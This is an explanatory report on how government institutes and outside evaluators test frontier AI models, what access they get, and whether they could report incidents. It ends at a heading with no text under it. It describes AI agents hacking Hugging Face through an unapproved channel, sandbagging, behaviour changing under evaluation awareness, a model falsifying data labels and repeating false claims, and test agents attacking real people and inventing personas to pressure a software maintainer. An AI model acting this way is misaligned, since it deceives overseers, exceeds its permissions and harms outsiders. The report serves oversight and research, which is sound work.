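# Government testers and outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies: what they see, what they may say, and whether they could report incidents

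## Who tests AI models before release, and why their view matters

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, they may let a few outsiders examine it. Some of these outsiders work for testing institutes, which are government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others work for contracted evaluators, which are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that examine a developer's models or records under an agreement with it, paid or unpaid.

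Much of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its release. They try to find out what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a network, while the developer still has time to act on the results. Until its release, the model is an internal model, which the developer may already be using. If it does damage during that period, the only people who find out may be the developer's own staff and any outsiders they have given access.

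An incident is an event in which an AI system or its developer's controls fail in a way that causes or risks serious harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes two that could happen entirely inside a company. A model might start running copies of itself outside its developer's control, or tamper with its successor's training. An actual incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that operate a computer by themselves over many steps) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Apollo Research argues that no test of the finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much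 earlier in development.

Hugging Face was a victim outside OpenAI and had its own reasons to speak up. If agents did the same thing to their own developer's servers, there would be no outside victim to report it. This is why evaluators are of interest as a possible reporting channel, meaning a way for an authority or the public to learn of an incident without depending on the developer's own report. How well an evaluator could do that job depends in part on what sort of body it is and who pays for it.

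### The four bodies

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. Its stated mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

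The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, established CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following a directive from President Biden. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into CAISI in June 2025. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

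The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, around the time of President Trump's executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". Its remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older abbreviation, CAISI, still heads the centre's published assessments.

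The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. It has no statute of its own, though in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Because the centre exists by departmental decision, the department can change its purpose, and has already done so.

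METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It relies on donations, including from AISI. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies for its evaluations and its own research and engineering.

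Apollo Research began in 2023 under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors' money but also commits itself to a public purpose. It specialises in studying scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. METR turns down company money, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks its clients to pay a fair market price and rules out any fee that depends on the result.

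Both are defensible ways to stay independent. Charging a fee is normal in older auditing industries, and it spares an evaluator from pleasing donors. But if a developer takes offence, Apollo stands to lose a client as well as its access. Apollo is also building a product to monitor AI agents, and it wants companies at the frontier of agent development or use as its first customers, which could include companies whose models it evaluates (Apollo Research, 2026, explaining its change of legal form). To offset these commercial interests, Apollo has reserved one seat on its three-person board for a "mission director" independent of the company and its funders, and has promised another if the board grows to six.

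### How an evaluation runs

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, describes the testing process in some detail. Evaluators differ in their practices but follow much the same order of steps.

The developer and the evaluator first agree on what the evaluator will receive and what it must keep confidential. The agreement may also include a right of approval, a contractual power for the developer to block or change what the evaluator publishes. AISI uses one set of code names for the companies and another for the individual tests, and keeps a list of who may know what. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) restricts even the identity of an unreleased model's developer to the researchers directly involved. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they also mean that if word of an incident did get out,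 suspicion would fall on only a few people.

Before a model arrives, AISI designs its tests and drafts the results report, leaving gaps for the numbers, because it may not have time later. Outside reviewers have had anywhere from less than a week with a model to more than twenty working days.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. The simplest form is the same connection a paying customer would have, but AISI asks for more. A released model has safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from doing harmful things. A tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, so AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off. It also asks for the developer's own test results and a guarantee that the developer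 will not log the testers' questions, because a developer that kept them could train its next model on them, even by accident. Some evaluators can also read the chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers or acts.

For the testing itself AISI described three tiers:

- **Light.** Automated tests cover many subjects quickly. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
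- **Standard.** If the automated tests turn up a worrying jump in ability, staff spend one to two weeks probing by hand and devising new attacks on the safeguards.
- **Elevated.** For the most serious findings, specialists spend several weeks trying to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, a practice known as red-teaming. AISI may also run an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

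AISI called this an ideal it was still working towards, and admitted that a less intensive test might miss something a more intensive one would find. An evaluator with less than a week cannot complete even the light tier with its checks. More time does not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, where a model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested and behave accordingly.

The evaluator reports privately to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to strengthen its safeguards before release. The report does not certify that the system is safe. AISI considered the science "too nascent" for anyone to give confident assurances of safety, and the company still decides whether to release the system. The report may then be published in full, published in summary, or kept private. METR opens a report with a redaction summary statement, a note on whether the removed material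 mattered to the report's conclusions.

All of this suits measuring a model, but it includes no step for an evaluator who unexpectedly finds an incident during testing.

### Testers, auditors, regulators and investigators

People use these words loosely when they talk about AI. The differences lie in what each can demand and what each has to disclose.

| Role | What it can demand | What it must disclose |
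|---|---|---|
| Tester | Whatever the developer has agreed to provide | Results to the developer; anything wider depends on the agreement |
| Auditor | The records needed to check a claim against a standard, under a contract or a law | A formal opinion, for the people who rely on the claim |
| Regulator | Information and changes to a product, with penalties for refusal | Whatever its statute requires, usually including the rules it sets |
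| Accident investigator | Evidence and testimony after the event, often by legal compulsion | Its findings on the cause, normally in public |

ABC News compares AI with car safety, where the US road safety agency crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and uses it to set national standards. Neither AISI nor CAISI does the equivalent for AI models. Both are part of government, but they are testers, not regulators, and they see a model because its developer agreed to show it.

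METR tests models, but when it reviews a developer's own risk report it works more like an auditor. After the Hugging Face hack it acted as an accident investigator, and two of its staff and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to form an independent picture of what the agents had done. Air crash investigators can compel an airline to hand over evidence, but METR was there with OpenAI's permission and had no such power.

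The term "auditor" makes the present arrangement sound stricter than it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations that the companies produce themselves, or on assessors whom the companies select. A company also picks its financial auditor, but it cannot sell shares to the public without one.

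### From occasional tests to desks inside the company

Early outside testing was modest. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. METR still says it worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon "to pilot" risk assessments, which is a much weaker claim than having audited them.

By 2024 critics were complaining that the companies barely used outside evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access since those first two models. The only recent case on the public record of a developer sharing an unreleased model with a specialist evaluator was Google DeepMind giving AISI access, which the critics considered minimal. Developers could point to the outside experts they had hired for red-teaming, but the critics replied that an expert who spends ten hours with a model is no substitute for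 a team with tests that took thousands of hours to build. Anthropic, for its part, said that working with METR had demanded significant scientific and engineering support from its staff.

That criticism no longer describes current practice. Later in 2024, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. In 2026 alone, METR has published a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of two Anthropic risk reports. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That exercise is part of a newer kind of work, the company-wide assessment, which goes beyond testing one model to review how a developer uses and oversees its AI.

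The newest kind of tester is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers committed to admitting such evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended that the assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that evaluators and companies agree in advance how to escalate serious findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access or their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

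OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September. Apollo's terms support that judgment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI restricts its access, Apollo can at least say so.

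## What each kind of access can reveal

Those access rules limit what Apollo's team can find at OpenAI. Every outside evaluator has similar limits, but public statements seldom give the details. "Independent experts tested the model" could mean that they questioned it for three days, or that they spent a month with several versions of it and the developer's own test results.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy to make such statements comparable. It separates three things that a developer can grant in varying amounts: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

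### Model, information and time

With black-box access, the evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and reads its responses, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on examples the evaluator chooses. White-box access opens up the rest, including the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while producing an answer. In its fullest form, it includes the weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model behaves.

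A developer can disclose a little or a lot about each of four subjects: the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. For its own tests, the minimum is an assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A more open developer would explain its methods and sample sizes, and a fully open one would provide complete reports and transcripts.

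Evaluators who have three weeks or less usually find only the obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version it releases differs slightly from the one the evaluators examined.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

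| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions saved during training, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Basic facts on most subjects, more on safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Test methods, deployment settings | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
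| AL3 | Activations, full access to the filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, rules on staff access | More than 20 working days | Models whose release depends on the results |

The levels follow the wording of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with the code's "best practice" and AL2 with its "state of the art", and they think developers could offer AL2 today. They found no case of a developer giving outside evaluators white-box access to a model whose weights it keeps private. Actual access can fall short even of AL1, as when Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

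More access to the model, more information or more time only partly makes up for a lack of the others. Seeing the model's word probabilities lets an evaluator reach firm results from fewer runs, which saves time. But an evaluator with only a week cannot read a thick file of internal test results. And a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even with the complete training data.

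### From queries to weights

Limited access to a model produces false negatives, where a test misses a danger that exists. Each deeper kind of access removes some of the causes of these errors.

An evaluator who can query only the customer version is subject to its safeguards, and query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. A helpful-only version avoids refusals, and an evaluator who can also switch the filters on and off can work out how much protection they provide. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives another reason for wanting a helpful-only version: safety training may suppress a tendency to deceive without removing it.

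The chain of thought helps explain a result. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, because it is refusing, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). The outcome looks the same in each case, but the chain of thought sometimes shows the reason.

The reasoning that models write out is becoming less informative, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a UK AISI test in which Astra could solve maths problems rated at about 31 minutes of human effort without writing any working. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was under four minutes. Evaluators can learn less from reading a model's working when the model can do more without it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than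 AISI had anticipated.

Rare behaviour causes false negatives too. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it never misbehaves in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 500 runs would miss a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs about 61% of the time. An evaluator who can see word probabilities can work out how likely the model was to give a particular bad answer without waiting for that answer to appear.

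Fine-tuning access can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting fails to bring out. The evaluator trains the model on examples of the task and measures how well it then performs, which gives a better estimate of the most it could do. This is especially useful if customers will also be able to fine-tune the model.

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or with recognising a test, that never appear in the model's text. Researchers have demonstrated most of these methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a private model can keep the weights on its own servers and give the evaluator an interface for the measurements.

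### Testing for deception when the model suspects a test

Apollo Research's work shows how much the depth of access matters. Its tests typically give a model a goal and some tools in a simulated workplace, and record whether the model deceives the people it works for. Apollo has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the findings listed in its *Scheming research* have become harder to interpret as the models have improved.

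In May 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In September it found both sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen. In July it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it used for comparison, which is reassuring only if those models were safe.

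Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and could read the model's chain of thought on two of those days. In one of Apollo's six simulated environments, Astra worked on model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of missing this behaviour in Astra.

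Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with prompts explaining that inaccurate data would harm welfare. At the earlier rate, Astra would have produced about 34 false labels, but it produced none. This suggests that the falsifications were related to the labels' apparent purpose rather than being random slips. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them.

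Apollo did not treat the drop from 36% to 0.17% as a great improvement. Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples on the "xhigh" reasoning setting and in 50.6% on "max". Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo also could not tell whether awareness of being tested had risen since GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had never had access to that model's chain of thought. It instead compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5, whose rate on "xhigh" was 27.7%.

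A model might notice that it is being tested and behave no differently. To find out whether this awareness matters, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of an earlier model, o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. This is good evidence that awareness caused better behaviour in o3, but o3 is only one model and is now well behind the frontier. Evaluators who can only send queries cannot run this experiment because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

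Counting only what models write also underestimates how often they notice that they are being tested. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal measurements linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. On the LessWrong forum, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the company's safety results.

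AISI, testing from outside, met the same difficulty. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That leaves very few cases without this thought to compare with the rest. The figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour for the evaluators 96% of the time, since it could consider the possibility without acting on it.

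Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of excusing bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. Evaluation awareness is a much stronger reason to doubt a clean result than a bad one. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

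As a remedy, Apollo asks for access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with reduced safeguards. It also asks for activations by default wherever an evaluator has reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Anthropic has dampened the internal signals of test awareness in some of its models, and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase. Apollo argues that developers that can do this should give outside evaluators an equivalent tool. This would make the tests more believable, but evaluators would still be testing only a model.

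### Training records, staff and logs

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the case for looking further back. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training that are no longer visible in the finished version. Apollo, which intends to carry out such assessments itself, admits to being very uncertain about this but thinks it likely. It proposes three kinds of check:

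- **Checkpoint tests.** The evaluator runs the same tests on versions of the model saved at different points in training.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines what went into the training, including the tasks, the model's attempts at them and the rewards it received.
- **Process reviews.** The developer records each problem its staff noticed during training and what they did about it, and the evaluator reviews the record.

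Process reviews can show how staff respond to bad behaviour in a model, which no test can. Staff may repair the faulty task that caused the behaviour, or add training that makes it go away. Either can be sensible in a given case. But if staff remove symptoms often enough, the model may end up looking good without having become any safer, and only the record of their decisions would show it. Reviewers can do these checks while training continues, so they need not delay a release.

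Evaluators can learn little about actual incidents from ordinary company documents. In the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues, the safeguards section includes a list of the *types* of incident that the developer tracks and, at the fullest level, the rules on which employees may use a model. An evaluator with all of this would know that the company tracks security breaches and restricts access to its newest model, but not whether a breach had happened or anyone had broken the rules. The taxonomy is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, and it leaves out interviews and activity logs.

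Interviews with employees can reveal some of what written records omit, such as near misses that nobody wrote up and rules that people routinely ignore. But employees may misremember, or hold back if they expect a manager to learn what they said. Interviews are most useful for deciding which records to request, and METR can make such requests when it reviews a company's internal use of AI.

Activity logs record who used which model, what commands an agent ran, which files left the company and what the monitoring system flagged. Developers already keep many of these records. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has monitored all work in which Astra uses tools, including training and evaluation runs, with a system that can call in staff to stop a task. The difficulty for an outsider is getting permission to see the logs.

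Logs can miss an incident if it happens on a system that nobody was recording. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore proposes that embedded evaluators test whether the monitors cover every place where the company uses its models internally, whether they would detect a model running outside the company's control, and whether the monitors, which are often the developer's own models, can be trusted. The paper also raises the concern of whether the company would properly disclose an incident it had noticed.

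### Five incidents

The differences between kinds of access are easiest to see with particular incidents. The entries below assume that the relevant records exist and that the evaluator is allowed to see them.

| Incident | Testing the model | Documents and interviews | Activity logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour during training | Possible with versions saved during training; the final one may show nothing | What staff noticed and how they responded | What the model did in training and what it got rewarded for |
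| Theft of model weights | Nothing | Security team's reports | Logins and large file transfers |
| Unauthorised internal change to a model | Possible, if the evaluator has the changed version and an earlier one | Approved changes, to compare with the actual ones | Who changed what, and when |
| Misuse of an internal model by staff | Whether the model could help, not whether it did | Rules on use; colleagues' suspicions | What each account asked for and received |
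| Safeguard failure | Good chance of finding the weakness | Known weaknesses and earlier failures | Whether anyone used the weakness, and for what |

Model testing is poor at detecting incidents because it measures what a model can do or tends to do. An incident is an event that took place at a certain time on certain computers, and most such events don't change the model.

Theft is the clearest example of an incident that studying a model cannot reveal. Copying the weights leaves the original unchanged, so even an evaluator with full white-box access would find no trace of the theft in the model. Misuse by staff is also hard to detect this way. Testing a helpful-only version might show that it would help an employee break into a rival's network, but not that an employee had asked it to.

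An unauthorised change alters a model, but the evaluator may not have the altered copy. The developer chooses which version to send, and the altered copy may be running elsewhere in the company. Even if the evaluator has it, black-box testing will probably miss a backdoor. An earlier version for comparison and a log of who edited the model would help more than extra weeks of testing. To investigate misbehaviour during training, the evaluator also needs the version that misbehaved, which the developer may have deleted.

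Testing is best at revealing safeguard failures. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, announced that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time its testers needed to find a general method had grown from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. But if every system has a weakness, finding one more is hardly an incident. It matters more whether somebody exploited the weakness before the developer fixed it, and an evaluator needs the logs to find that out.

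Outside testing was never meant to answer such questions. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's findings, test its safety claims by other methods and add to its capacity, but does not include looking for incidents among their jobs. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Most of the access outsiders have received so far is for auditing before release, while most of the evidence in the table falls under monitoring and incident investigation.

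### Why developers limit access

Developers have real reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these reasons for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and from evaluators, and Google supported the project. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government testers.

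Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its outputs, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. An evaluator might expose secrets by accident, lose a password to an intruder, or keep access after the work ends. They rate these risks for six types of access, from plain queries up to model internals, training data and the computers themselves, so that a developer can match its precautions to the access it grants.

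Charnock and colleagues give more specific examples. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A helpful-only version would be valuable to a criminal. An evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An evaluator with deep access could therefore cause an incident. This is a sound argument for protecting the access but a weaker one for refusing it, and neither paper concludes that access should be refused. Hurel and colleagues complain that developers restrict access because there are no agreed precautions, which deprives evaluators of information they need.

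Outsiders sometimes can't run their own tests for practical reasons. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a case where the company asked them to review its methods and evidence instead. The experiments were large simulations of the worst case, and few organisations outside the major developers had the equipment or expertise to run them. Such a review can catch a bad inference, but it is much less likely to uncover something the company missed or left out, because the reviewers start from the evidence the company collected.

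Several proposals aim to keep the developer's weights and data hidden from the evaluator, and the evaluator's test questions hidden from the developer. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer where the test can run without either side seeing what the other put in. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools still need to become faster and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale. The tools would also work best for questions that both sides had agreed in advance, which makes them less suited to finding incidents that nobody has thought to ask about.

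Developers can already use simpler measures, such as giving evaluators temporary accounts, logging every file they open, or having them read sensitive documents in a supervised room. For training data, Apollo suggests that the evaluator write instructions for an AI grader. The developer would run the grader on the data and return only the scores.

How well these measures work depends on the kind of secret. Apollo points out that training data is valuable in bulk, so a developer can let evaluators analyse it on company computers and limit how much they can take out. But an important idea about how to train a model may fit into two sentences, and no technical control can stop an evaluator from remembering it, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

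## The UK AI Security Institute: access by consent

No British law requires a developer to show AISI a model, and AISI cannot search a company's computers or fine a company that refuses. Ministers have defended this voluntary arrangement by citing its success. But it came under strain in July 2026, when some of the models AISI was testing acted against real people on the internet, and again in September, when the White House asked two American developers to withhold their new models from Britain.

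### What the agreements say

AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The British government published a memorandum of understanding with each company in 2025. These memoranda record what the parties intend to do together and are not legally binding. They promise cooperation with AISI in general terms, but do not entitle it to access a particular model by a particular date.

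In a December 2025 research memorandum, Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with AISI and to publish joint findings. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers testing for dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards, and researching how society can withstand AI's effects.

The detailed terms for testing are not public. Outsiders do not know how long before a release a developer must give AISI its model, which version it must provide, what AISI has agreed to keep secret, or whether the developer can ask for changes to a report. They also do not know what AISI may do if it comes across an incident inside the company, which is the most important term for anyone who hopes to use AISI as a reporting channel.

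AISI's published work shows some of the access it gets. It can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests about hacking. Its staff have attacked the systems that frontier developers use to monitor their internal agents, looking for weaknesses. It also publishes results that developers would probably prefer to keep quiet. On 21 July 2026 it announced that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

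If developers have a right to approve AISI's reports, they have evidently not used it to suppress findings like these, which concern what a model did in AISI's own tests. A report that a company's staff had ignored an alarm or lost a set of weights would be more awkward for the developer, and nothing in AISI's list of posts since early 2024 exposes a lapse of that kind at a named company.

### What freedom of information law can reach

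AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Anyone can request information from the department, which normally has 20 working days to provide it or explain why it won't. Two of the Act's exemptions are relevant to information that developers give AISI.

Section 41 protects information given in confidence. It applies if the department obtained the information from someone else and disclosing it would allow somebody to sue for breach of confidence. Courts generally ask whether the information was really confidential, whether the recipient knew or should have known that it was, and whether disclosure would harm the person who supplied it. A developer's internal test results, supplied under a confidentiality agreement, would almost certainly meet these conditions.

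This exemption is "absolute" under the Act, so the department does not have to weigh the public interest as it usually would. The public interest is still relevant, because a person sued for breach of confidence can argue that it justified the disclosure. But secrecy is the default, and a requester would need a strong reason to overcome it, such as evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger to the public.

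Section 43 covers trade secrets and other information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, or would be likely to. The exemption is "qualified", which means that even if the harm is real, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The department must also explain how disclosure would cause the harm. It could probably do so for a description of how a developer trains its models, but would find it harder for the bare fact that a model had misbehaved.

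The exemption that applies depends partly on who produced the document. Section 41 covers information obtained from someone else, which excludes AISI's own measurements, although a report might include passages that reveal what a developer supplied. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's deal with the airline Ryanair, the Information Tribunal held that a negotiated agreement is not information that one party obtained from the other. Section 41 would therefore probably not protect the whole of AISI's testing agreements. The department could still rely on section 43, but it would have to argue that secrecy served the public better than disclosure.

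It could also use other exemptions, including those for national security, relations with other countries, and ongoing research that the department intends to publish. AISI shares work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Act gives absolute protection to any information that GCHQ supplied or that relates to GCHQ.

A requester also has to know what to ask for, and the department can sometimes refuse even to confirm that it holds the information. The Act therefore works much better for getting details of a known incident than for discovering an unknown one. The exemptions allow the department to refuse a request but do not forbid publication, so AISI can still publish anything it has no separate duty to keep confidential.

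### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through a network used to hide where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had been trying to get malicious code into a real software project.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI did 122 runs in total with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It left internet access open and turned off the developers' hacking filters to measure the most that the models could do.

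In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept the agent's code, which the maintainer refused to do. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

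Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so the number of affected runs is a better guide to how often the models misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts it at nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, which leaves one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, or about 3%. These figures are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

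AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in its instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, since it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone at AISI noticed. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. If the agent had not tried to disguise its traffic, AISI might have learned of the attack from its targets.

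#### Who was told, and when

Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run, isolated the machines involved and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It informed GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its account and a longer technical report on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that GitHub confirmed a breach of its terms of service. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted the other affected parties and arranged an independent review by METR.

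In its announcement, AISI does not say when it told Anthropic or OpenAI, and it mentions no report to a regulator. It presents the disclosure as a way to help others learn from the experience rather than as a legal requirement.

AISI investigated 122 runs and published the results in only a week, and it named the models and admitted its own mistakes. But it was well placed to be open. The incident happened on its own machines, so it had all the logs and did not need a developer's permission to look at them. It would also have had trouble keeping the matter secret, because the maintainer had already challenged the code in public, and a member of the public had opened it in a secure environment and recognised it as malicious. If the incident had happened on a developer's servers, AISI would have had to ask the developer for the evidence and might have been required to keep it confidential.

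#### The pause and the restart

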